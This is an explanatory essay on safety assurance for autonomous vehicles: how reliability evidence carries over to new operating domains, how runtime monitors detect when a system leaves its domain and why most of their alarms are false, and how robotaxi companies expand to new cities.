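This argument doesn't apply to all design work. The list of ODD parameters and the data quality requirements determine what the new tests cover. If engineers carry over a list that omits mountain roads, their new tests will probably omit them too. The reuse of Ariane 4's guidance software failed in a similar way, because the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory and nobody tested the software against it. An assessor should examine the parameter list and data requirements more closely than the credited architecture, even though EASA's list treats them alike.

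EASA also lists the same 42 objectives whether the second airport is nearly identical to the first or lies in a snowy valley. Focusing on the differences reduces the work when the airports are similar, but EASA doesn't state how much the old test results may count towards the new performance claim.

A maker that wants to serve many airports can avoid repeated approvals by seeking approval for a whole class of airports from the start. Its ODD would specify permitted runway sizes, surfaces and surroundings, and would cover any airport that met the description. But the maker then has to show that the detector works at airports it has never seen, and each airport tested counts as one trial. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector would fail to meet its limit at fewer than 5% of airports in the class, the maker would have to test it at 59 randomly chosen ones without a failure. Testing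 at 59 airports is far too much work for a maker that wants to serve three, but it could be worthwhile for one that wants to serve 500, as long as it can find the 25 or so where the detector might still fall short.

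## Counting evidence from the old domain in the new one

When the shuttle's operator applies to run in a second town, it can offer the authorities its log of 50,000 trips without a failure. EASA's rules don't settle how much this log should count towards the new claim. Engineers can estimate this by recalculating the old results for the new town's mix of conditions. Alternatively, an assessor can state how confident they are that the new town is no harder than the old one, and use that to calculate the minimum that the old log proves.

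### Accepting everything or nothing

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that assessors tend either to accept old evidence in full or to discard it. If an authority accepted a log from a dry city in full, it could approve the shuttle for a rainy city, where the shuttle fails more often than its limit allows.

IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, has the opposite rule. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, which they consider too strict. After a small change, the old trips are no longer a sample of what the operator wants to predict, but they are still relevant, though less so, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Discarding them does the most harm when failures must be very rare,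 because even with the old record there is seldom enough evidence. If the old trips were discarded, the shuttle would need another 100,000 trips without a failure, which would take almost seven years. Applied literally, the rule would also exclude the existing log every spring, when the weather on the same streets improves.

### Reweighting by condition

Suppose a better detector has halved the shuttle's failure rate in rain to 1 trip in 10,000, while its rate in dry weather is still 1 in 100,000. If these rates carry over to a new city, engineers can find the overall rate there by weighting them by how often it rains. A city where it rains 10% of the time would have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 failures per 100,000 trips, and one where it rains 40% of the time would have 4.6. The shuttle's limit is 3 per 100,000, so it meets the limit in the first city but not in the second.

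The operator doesn't know the true rates, only that its 50,000 trips in the first city had no failures. It can still limit how much worse the second city could be:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} \times \max_c \frac{P_{\text{new}}(c)}{P_{\text{old}}(c)}$$

Here $R$ is the overall failure rate and $P(c)$ is the share of trips in condition $c$. Rain is four times as common in the second city, so the failure rate there is at most four times as high, which happens if all the failures occur in rain. The 50,000 old trips therefore count as at least 12,500 new ones.

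In a third city, 85% of trips are dry, 10% are rainy and 5% are in snow, which the shuttle has never driven in. The dry and rainy trips contribute 1.85 failures per 100,000. The old data contain no information about the snowy trips, which could add anything from 0 to 5,000. In the formula for the maximum, the share of snow in the old city is zero, so there is no upper limit and the old log provides no evidence for the overall claim.

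The old data do show how reliable the shuttle would have to be in snow. To stay within 3 failures per 100,000 trips overall, it can fail on at most 23 in 100,000 snowy trips. Even if the failure rates in dry and rainy weather were known exactly, showing at 95% confidence that the shuttle meets this limit would take about 13,000 snowy trips without a failure. At 40 trips a day, 5% of them in snow, this would take about 18 years, so the operator would do better to keep the shuttle in its depot when it snows.

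Reweighting's weak point is its assumption that the failure rate in each condition stays the same. Rain on cobbles, for example, may be harder than rain on asphalt. Finer categories help, but leave fewer old trips in each. Popov (2025) argues in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* that a car's probability of catastrophic failure per mile typically varies with road conditions, so an assessment needs a model with several variables instead of a single rate.

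### Conservative Bayesian inference

The second method allows for doubt about whether the old results carry over. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, and together these probabilities are the *prior*. Evidence then raises the probability of the rates that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a car fails in 1 driving scenario in 10,000, and otherwise believes that it fails in 1 in 1,000. The car then completes 200 scenarios without a failure. The chance of this is 98.0% at the lower rate and 81.9% at the higher one, so the assessor's confidence in the lower rate rises to

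$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.980}{0.8 \times 0.980 + 0.2 \times 0.819} \approx 0.827$$

The failure rate could have any value, and nobody can justify a probability for each one. A convenient guess at these probabilities may be more optimistic than the evidence supports. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits these beliefs.

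If the target is at most 1 failure per 1,000 scenarios, the worst prior is almost the same as the one in the example, with the remaining 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused at least one failure in the 200 scenarios, and a lower one would meet the target. So the assessor can claim a confidence of at least 0.827 that the car meets the target, if the stated belief is sound and the scenarios are independent.

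Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this method to carry evidence from one domain to another. In their example of an unchanged car that drives the same streets in winter and then in summer, the assessor states three beliefs:

- With 80% confidence, the failure rate in winter is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, the failure rate in summer is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 90% confidence, the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

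The third belief, the "no worse than" assumption, connects the old evidence to the new claim. The paper reports that adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises confidence in meeting the target of 1 in 1,000 from 0.844 to about 0.899. It also reports that these winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

### Checking the example

The two confidence figures are too high for the beliefs stated. This prior fits all three:

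| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

With 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.827 with no winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 winter scenarios. The method's result is the lowest confidence that any permitted prior gives, so it can't be higher than these values. Either the paper's calculation used a further assumption or the printed figures are wrong.

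Salako and colleagues had already proved that a prior of this form is the worst case for these beliefs, so their formula gives the exact results:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence, with 200 summer scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |
| 50,000 | 0.053 |

By this formula, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the published figure of 120 is at least the right order of magnitude. The reduction is still small. Without winter evidence, reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios, and no amount of winter evidence reduces that number by more than about 260.

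Reweighting would make the winter record count for far more. In the paper's illustrative figures, adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so ordinary scenarios rise from 86% to 91%. If the failure rate for each kind stayed the same, the overall failure rate could rise by at most 6%, and 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones. But summer may bring new difficulties, such as more cyclists or low evening sun, which the assessor allows for with the remaining 10% of doubt.

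Evidence from the old domain can count for more when there is a great deal of it. Salako and colleagues consider a company that wants 95% confidence that its cars cause at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles in a new city, roughly the American average for human drivers. The company starts out 90% confident that the rate is at least a hundred times lower. With no other evidence, it needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality in the new city. If it has already driven 460 million miles elsewhere without a fatality, and is 95% confident that the new city is no worse, their formula reduces this to about 17 million.

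### When good news lowers confidence

The fall after 2,200 winter scenarios follows from the stated beliefs, although it looks like a mistake. The longer the car drives in winter without failing, the more likely it becomes that its winter failure rate is zero. In the prior above, a winter rate of zero always goes with a summer rate just over the limit. After 50,000 winter scenarios, this case outweighs all the others.

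The assessor's three beliefs don't rule out the possibility that a car that is perfect in winter must be slightly too dangerous in summer, though hardly anyone would believe this. Salako and colleagues suggest treating such a result as a sign that the assessor may have left out something the evidence supports.

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) describe a belief, *unconditional improvement*, that stops a perfect winter record from counting against the summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new situation is no worse than the old one, whatever the old failure rate turns out to be. With 200 summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence then approaches 0.915 as the winter record grows. They proved only this limit, so their result doesn't show how much confidence 1,000 winter scenarios would add.

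The stronger belief needs stronger evidence. One of their examples is a system to which engineers add an independent safety monitor. Barring a design error, the new system can then fail only where the old one also failed. A change of domain is comparable if the failure rate in each condition stays the same and the conditions that are hard for the system become rarer. Engineers can argue this if they have tested which conditions are hard for *their* detector. If they know only that rain is generally hard for cameras, they can defend only the weaker belief.

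The choice of belief can greatly change the result, which gives a developer a reason to pick the belief that gives the highest confidence. Salako and colleagues call doing so "an unethical and dangerous practice".

### "No worse than" in regulation

Regulators often use this idea without quantifying it. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what existed before. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can use a simplified route to approval by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Arguments from a good service record (proven in use) rest on a similar claim. None of these specifies how confident the assessor must be in the comparison, or how much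 new evidence that confidence can replace.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that it can be too optimistic to start from what is known about the old system and then update it with tests of the new one, even if the new system is certainly no worse and the method therefore seems cautious.

Suppose the old detector misses either 1 pedestrian in 1,000 or 1 in 10, with equal probability. An assessor who assumes the new detector has one of these same two rates, and sees it find 100 pedestrians without a miss, can practically rule out 1 in 10, which leaves an expected miss rate of about 1 in 1,000. But if the old rate was 1 in 10, the new detector might have improved to 1 in 100. A detector that misses 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of passing the test, so the assessor can't rule it out. Replacing 1 in 10 with 1 in 100 in the calculation therefore raises the expected miss rate to 3.6 in 1,000, because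 the test is less likely to reveal the lower rate.

### Where the 90% comes from

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90% on the smaller share of adverse scenarios in summer, but no calculation connects the two. Salako and colleagues recommend prudent use of historical evidence about similar systems. If a company had made 20 moves to towns that looked no harder, and 18 had proved to be no harder, its best estimate of how often such judgements are right would be 90%. But with so few moves, it could claim with 95% confidence only that the true figure is above about 72%, and few operators have made even 20 moves.

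If the belief is weaker, adding winter evidence can lower the result. When the assessor's confidence that summer is no worse lies between 20% and 80%, the formula gives 0.765 with 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, but 0.827 with no winter evidence. The 90% is therefore the most important number in the argument, and an authority should ask where it came from before looking at the length of the old log.

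The example is also purely numerical, with made-up beliefs and failure-free scenarios. Nobody has yet shown on a real fleet that confidence calculated this way matches what happens after a move. The example keeps the car's software fixed, so an operator that retrains its detector for the new domain can't use the result directly. But the 2022 paper on unconditional improvement covers changes to the system, and *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) studies assessors who have some prior confidence that a system contains no faults. That confidence is plausible for a simple shutdown device, but hard to defend for a pedestrian detector with millions of parameters.

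Most importantly, the operator cannot make this assumption when the new domain is harder. The second town has tram tracks and service after dark, so no honest assessor would be 90% confident that it is no worse than the hospital loop. The operator can still divide the new service into parts and, after reweighting, count the old log towards daytime trips on streets without trams. Trips at night or across tram tracks need separate evidence.

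### What the old log has to record

Reweighting works only if the log includes the conditions of each trip. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a fuller record, using the example of a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Each time the monitor decides, the log stores the software version, the sensor data and the driving conditions. Analysts later work out whether the decision was right. If the monitor braked, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

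In one hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A coarser log might record these only as four failures. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who uses the coarser log can be overconfident even with conservative Bayesian inference, because the method is conservative only about the evidence it is given. They also restrict their results to periods between significant changes of software or environment, so an operator can't simply combine logs from two towns.

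A long log without failures can also be misleading if the trips aren't independent. The shuttle may have had months of mild weather, during which even a poor detector would have done well. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, any doubt about independence makes confidence rise at first and then fall towards zero as the failure-free record grows, because a lasting run of easy conditions explains the record increasingly well. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include such doubts in the calculation.

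### Measuring how representative the evidence is

Both methods depend on how closely the old conditions match the new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure this for a scenario suite, which is a collection of driving situations for training or testing. They consider only conditions inside the ODD and compare the share of each condition in the suite, $\hat\pi_k$, with its share in the target domain, $\theta_k$. One of their two measures is the total variation distance:

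$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat\pi_k - \theta_k|$$

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two domains have no conditions in common. The distance between the cities with 10% and 40% rain is 0.3.

Engineers usually know the suite's shares exactly but have to estimate the domain's shares from limited observations. The method therefore combines these observations with a prior guess about the domain, varies the weight of that guess, and gives a range of distances. A wide range means that engineers need more data about the domain.

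The paper's demonstration uses 32 combinations of weather, road, time, traffic and speed, and an artificial suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately contains too many difficult ones. The reported distance between the suite and the domain is 0.001 to 0.005, which the paper interprets as highly representative. But this distance grows almost exactly in proportion to the weight of the prior guess, and would be zero without one. This is what would happen if the "observations" of the domain were the suite's own scenarios. Comparing the suite directly with the frequencies assumed for the domain gives a distance of about 0.11. The method may still be sound, but the domain's frequencies have to come from a separate source, such as weather records and traffic counts. The paper acknowledges that both sets of data often have the same origin, and that this can hide shared biases.

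Even a very small distance isn't enough to show that failures are rare. If the distance is 0.0045, a condition that the suite omits could make up 0.45% of real trips. A shuttle that always failed in that condition would have 4,500 failures per million trips, 150 times its limit. For a safety claim, engineers should also check the ratio between each condition's share of real trips and its share of the suite, which would reveal the omission.

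The 2026 paper proposes using this measure in future to support the assessor's confidence that a new domain is no worse than the old one. The distance isn't enough on its own because it is the same in both directions. It is 0.3 whether the shuttle moves from the city with 10% rain to the one with 40% or the other way, so someone still has to show in which conditions the detector performs worse.

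## Noticing when a system has left its domain

The evidence for the shuttle, old or new, applies only inside its ODD, which excludes fog. If fog comes down when the shuttle is halfway round the loop, the safety case no longer covers the trip, but the pedestrian detector goes on producing outputs as before, and the shuttle keeps driving unless something makes it stop. The system, or a person watching it, therefore has to notice that conditions are outside the ODD soon enough to respond safely.

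Engineers mainly use two kinds of monitor to detect when a system has left its domain. An ODD monitor measures operating conditions, such as speed and rainfall, and compares them with the declared limits. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the model's inputs resemble the training data. EASA asks for both in its guidance.

### Checking the measured conditions

An ODD monitor is usually a short list of rules. The shuttle's monitor might check the rain gauge against a limit of 2.5 mm an hour, the clock against the time of sunset, and the satellite position against a map of the loop. These rules are ordinary software, so engineers can read and test them the same way they would the door lock.

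*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center. The learned component detects people in camera images, so that an air taxi doesn't land on anyone. In the tests, a six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people. The detector's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a virtual fence around part of an airfield.

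The team made twelve flights and deliberately broke the limits on half of them, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 images:

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were right) | Recall (share of people found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Discarding images from outside the ODD clearly helped. But a height of 80 m is far above the 50 m limit, so the test doesn't show whether the limit is in the right place. Testing that would require comparing images from 45 m and 55 m. The detector also missed 13% of the mannequins inside its ODD, in daylight and good weather, and a monitor that only keeps the detector within its ODD can't prevent those misses.

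Before the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down. Every measured condition was within its limits, so none of them could trigger the ODD monitor's alarm.

An ODD monitor also depends on measurements that may be wrong or late. The drone's monitor calculated height by subtracting the ground level on a map from the drone's satellite-measured altitude, so an error in the map would cause an error in the height. In Atlanta, flooding trapped Waymo's driverless taxis before officials issued the warning that the company's weather monitoring uses, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

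### Checking whether an input looks familiar

Suppose a carnival procession of people wearing giant papier-mâché heads crosses the shuttle's loop at noon on a dry day. The road, speed, weather and time are all within the ODD, but the model's training data contained nothing like these pedestrians. An out-of-distribution detector should flag images of them.

The simplest detectors reduce each image to a few numbers. Torens and colleagues used brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the number of edges. They measured these for the training images and looked for extreme values that had too few training examples for the model to be trusted there.

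On the flight with the taped lens, the first three measures were much the same as on the other flights, so they would not have revealed the fault. The edge measure was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the rest, so any cutoff between these values would have separated the two groups.

None of the four methods is likely to flag the carnival, because a picture of giant heads is about as bright and detailed as a picture of ordinary heads. Flagging it takes a method that responds to what is in the picture, and such methods are harder to build and check.

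Out-of-distribution detectors also miss dangers that look familiar. Black ice looks much like wet asphalt, and a single image doesn't show that the shuttle is going too fast. A detector may also have learned to accept conditions outside the ODD if its training data includes them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only 64% of the training images in a public runway dataset were inside the ODD for their landing system, and they removed the rest before training.

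A model can also make mistakes on familiar inputs inside its ODD. Dario and colleagues therefore add a third monitor, which checks the model itself for signs of error. It records the ranges of the model's internal values during correct detections in training, and rejects a new output if the values that accompany it fall outside those ranges.

They tried all three monitors on a runway detector, using 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. The first two columns of results are shares of all images, and the last follows from them:

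| Monitor | Errors that got through | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have stopped about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The outputs they accepted were wrong almost as often as without monitoring. Dario and colleagues take the combined result as a sign that the monitors complement one another, but conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

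The check for unfamiliar images did better on images that the team had deliberately spoiled. It stopped every error on images that were badly out of focus or very noisy, but only by rejecting every image. With the strongest frosted-glass blur, it missed errors on 12% of the images. In the thickest artificial fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the runway detector was still right on 71% of them. That is acceptable if the ODD excludes fog, but otherwise the system loses many correct detections.

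### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the domain. A monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others, which sounds like good performance. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are outside the domain, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 1,998 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 0.045$$

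or about 1 in 22. The monitor isn't faulty. Inputs inside the domain are so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more alarms than the rare exits do. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

Real monitors may have false-alarm rates above 2%. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's stated reasoning with the path it plans. On 91 safe plans, the monitors in the better group each raised between 18 and 38 false alarms, a rate of at least about 20%. At that rate, if 1 plan in 1,000 were unsafe, no more than about 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

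If the shuttle makes 40 ten-minute trips a day and each minute of driving counts as one input, the monitor with the 2% rate raises about eight false alarms a day and one real alarm every two or three days. If every alarm stops the shuttle in the road, and one such stop in 10,000 causes an accident, false alarms alone cause 20 accidents per million trips. That is two thirds of the 30 failures that the authorities allow, so false alarms reduce safety as well as costing money.

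The operator will be tempted to loosen the threshold, because staff deal with false alarms every day, whereas a missed exit usually leaves no trace until someone gets hurt. Suppose a looser setting cuts false alarms to 0.2% but catches only 60% of exits. About 1 alarm in 4 is now real, and the service runs much more smoothly, but missed exits rise from 5 to 40 per 100,000 inputs. The threshold should therefore be part of the safety case, so that nobody can change it without reconsidering the argument.

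Waiting for an alarm to persist for three seconds would remove many brief false alarms without changing the threshold. It would also delay the response to real alarms, and a shuttle at 25 km/h covers 21 metres in those three seconds.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms are worth tolerating when a monitor watches simulated robot arms for failure. Stopping a failing attempt saves time, but stopping a good one wastes it. With the paper's figures for time saved and wasted, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A monitor's threshold can also fail to generalise, just as the model it monitors can. One monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks.

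They also tried choosing the threshold that minimised lost service time. In five of eight set-ups, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data. In these simulations the only harm from a failure was lost time, so the result is no guide to setting a monitor that protects people. But it does show that a company could end up with a monitor that raises no alarms if it set its thresholds by lost service time alone.

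### Responding to an exit

The usual last resort is a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the vehicle to a stop in the safest place it can reach. (In May 2026, an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced this phrase with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the draft UN rules.) The system can also hand control to a person or continue in a restricted way, for instance at walking pace.

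Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this ODD. Three narrower claims support it:

- The truck correctly determines the road type and the amount of snowfall.
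- It recognises from these values that it has left the ODD.
- It then carries out the minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Loba and colleagues start from a general template that has only the first two claims, and they add the third for the trucks. The third claim is easy to overlook, but it matters because correctly classifying a blizzard as outside the ODD makes a truck no safer if it keeps driving.

A failure at any step leaves the truck driving in conditions it can't handle. If it measures heavy snow correctly 99% of the time, recognises that the snow puts it outside its domain 99.9% of the time and completes the manoeuvre 98% of the time, it still mishandles about 3 such cases in 100.

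Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the trucks in service fail to detect heavy snowfall and how often a manoeuvre ends in a safe state. If either figure crosses its limit, the company looks for the cause. It may then correct the limit, narrow the ODD, change the sensors or revise the argument. The first figure is hard to obtain because a truck doesn't log a snowfall it fails to detect. The company would have to compare its logs with another source, such as weather radar.

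The response also has to come in time. In simulations reported in *Dual Stress* (2026), full braking from the moment of the alarm avoided a collision in 82 of 85 cases. The researchers had not yet tried the same braking when there was no alarm, so it isn't clear how much the alarm's timing contributed.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response, a deadline and a responsible authority for each monitored condition. For the shuttle, this might look as follows (the values are invented):

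| Condition | Signal and threshold | Response and deadline | Who lets service resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Gauge on the roof reads 2.2 mm an hour | Drive to the next stop and wait there | Control room |
| Fog | Visibility sensor reads under 200 m | Slow to walking pace within 5 seconds, then pull over | Control room |
| Blurred camera | Too few edges for 1 second | Stop at once | Technician, after cleaning the lens |

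The rain threshold is set below the ODD's limit of 2.5 mm an hour to allow for measurement error and the drive to the next stop. The operator also needs a rule for resuming service, such as waiting until rain has stayed below 2 mm an hour for ten minutes. Otherwise the shuttle could stop and start repeatedly when the rain is close to the threshold.

False alarms are less disruptive when the system responds to them more gently. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the robot arms attempt a short recovery movement instead of starting again, the overhead from the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Similarly, the shuttle can slow down for a doubtful alarm and stop fully only for a clear one.

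Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready. If a truck driver needs ten seconds to take over at 80 km/h, the truck travels about 220 metres before then. A driver who has had 21 false alarms for every real one may also react more slowly. The new UN rules distinguish systems that need a person as a fallback from those that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the supplier AUTOCRYPT. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise such systems.

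The United Nations (2026) received draft Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless countries object within six months of the official notice.

### Estimating uncertainty for each condition

The monitors described so far accept or reject an input. Some researchers instead estimate how reliable the model is in the current conditions. These estimates also show where the ODD's limits may be wrong.

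In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested a detector on a public set of driving images containing 24,650 people. Its recall was 0.65 both overall and on clear days, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people. Their method combines this result with a neutral starting assumption to estimate a recall of 0.25 in those conditions, and marks the estimate as highly uncertain.

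With only 22 people, the true recall could plausibly be between about 10% and 45%. Herd and colleagues say this uncertainty would justify either restricting use in such fog or collecting more data there. Restricting use is safer in the meantime, since even the top of that range is well below 65%.

The method can update its estimates during service, even when the system isn't sure what the conditions are. If the system is 80% sure that there is fog and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather. But if the system often mistakes clear days for foggy ones, easy successes on clear days make the detector seem more reliable in fog than it is. This effect is strongest for conditions with little data, where the operator most needs an accurate estimate.

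Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine measured conditions with the model's uncertainty in a single confidence score for automated parking. To estimate the model's uncertainty, they run the network several times with random parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the confidence score falls. The method is a proof of concept, and it can miss errors when the network gives the same wrong answer every time.

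### Correcting and widening the ODD

Every exit also provides information about whether the ODD is right. Manufacturers will have to collect some of this information anyway to meet the UN's reporting rules. For each alarm, the shuttle should store the images, the measured conditions, the response and the outcome. Engineers can then sort the alarms by cause.

If the rain gauge stopped the shuttle on 60 days in a year, the operational design domain (ODD) may be too narrow for the town. If the out-of-distribution detector raises alarms every Saturday while all the measured conditions are within their limits, the ODD probably lacks a parameter, and the engineers can look for what differs on Saturdays, such as a street market.

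Near-exits are useful because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Suppose the detector must find every pedestrian within 30 metres. In drizzle it first detects people at 40 metres on average, but at 2.4 mm of rain an hour the average falls to 32 metres. Nobody has been hurt, but some pedestrians are probably already closer than 30 metres when the detector first finds them. The operator should lower the rain limit until engineers have improved the detector. It can do this the same day because it would be claiming that the system is safe in fewer conditions, although the system would also have to stop more often.

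Widening the ODD requires new evidence, and the service log contains little of it because a shuttle that always stops when rain reaches 2.5 mm an hour records almost nothing about heavier rain. To collect this evidence, the operator can have a human driver take over in heavier rain while the detector keeps running without controlling the vehicle. Engineers later compare the detector's outputs with what was in the street.

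Suppose the operator wants to raise the limit to 4 mm an hour, and 3% of trips have rain between the old limit and the new one. The detector would again need about 20,000 encounters without a miss. With 40 trips a day and someone stepping out on one trip in ten, a single shuttle would need more than 450 years to collect them, and a fleet of 100 would need four and a half years. Service data can still reveal a badly failing detector, but most of the evidence has to come from staged encounters, test tracks and simulation. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a simulator being developed for this purpose, which generates scenarios at the edges of an ODD so that engineers can refine its limits.

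Expanding the domain in small steps keeps the new evidence needed for each step manageable. The operator could first allow driving in heavier rain at walking pace, then at 15 km/h in daylight, and leave rain at dusk until later. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a similar progression. The company says that its system already handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is using the same approach to extend the system to snow.

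Software can generate new limits, but experts have to review them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used an algorithm to derive ODD limits from simulated parking runs. Under certain conditions, one resulting rule puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if the rain isn't too heavy. At 60 km/h in light rain under those conditions, the car would be both inside and outside its ODD, so a monitor could not use these rules to determine whether to stop it.

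## What driverless car services show about moving to new cities

Driverless taxi companies are already doing what the shuttle's operator wants to do, on a much larger scale. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In the five areas with published crash results, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and results in the newer areas are similar to those in the older ones. The other ten areas are too new to judge. Waymo's clearest failures have been in floods and at freeway roadworks. Most of these failures ended without a collision, so crash statistics hardly reflect them.

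### How a company enters a city

Waymo enters a city in stages. It first maps and tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel, according to eWeek's *Waymo Hits the Road in Three New Cities* (2025). Next, the cars drive with nobody behind the wheel but carry only employees. Fast Company (2025) called this one of the last big milestones before public service. Finally, Waymo admits members of the public, a few at a time.

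Zoox, an Amazon company, follows a similar order. Its taxi has no steering wheel, so nobody could take over during early tests. Zoox therefore starts by mapping a new city and testing there with ordinary cars that carry similar sensors and a safety driver. It then brings in the taxi, first for employees and later for the public. Evidence from the early tests has to transfer from the ordinary cars to the taxi, as well as from one city to another. Zoox opened in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later.

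According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its system's driving in a new city with a baseline from earlier experience, looks for local peculiarities and refines the AI where necessary. It validates the result on the road and in simulation, then includes it in a regular software release. So Waymo maintains one shared system instead of training a separate one for each city. A change for Denver can also affect driving in Phoenix, so the tests have to cover both. The maps and the limits on where and when the cars may drive are still specific to each city.

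Waymo also states that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no figures. In an earlier post, Waymo (2025) cited its expansion from Phoenix to other cities as validation that the system can handle new ones. The expansion shows that Waymo judged its system ready, but checking that judgement requires results from each city.

### Opening in Denver before the snow

The cities in Waymo's published results have hardly any snow, so Denver is a real change of domain. Waymo announced the move in September 2025 and tested there over the winter with people in the driver's seat. But that winter was warm and dry, as Fish reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026). Waymo told the broadcaster Denver7 that it had years of experience operating its cars in snow, and that data from snowier cities such as Minneapolis would benefit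 the whole fleet.

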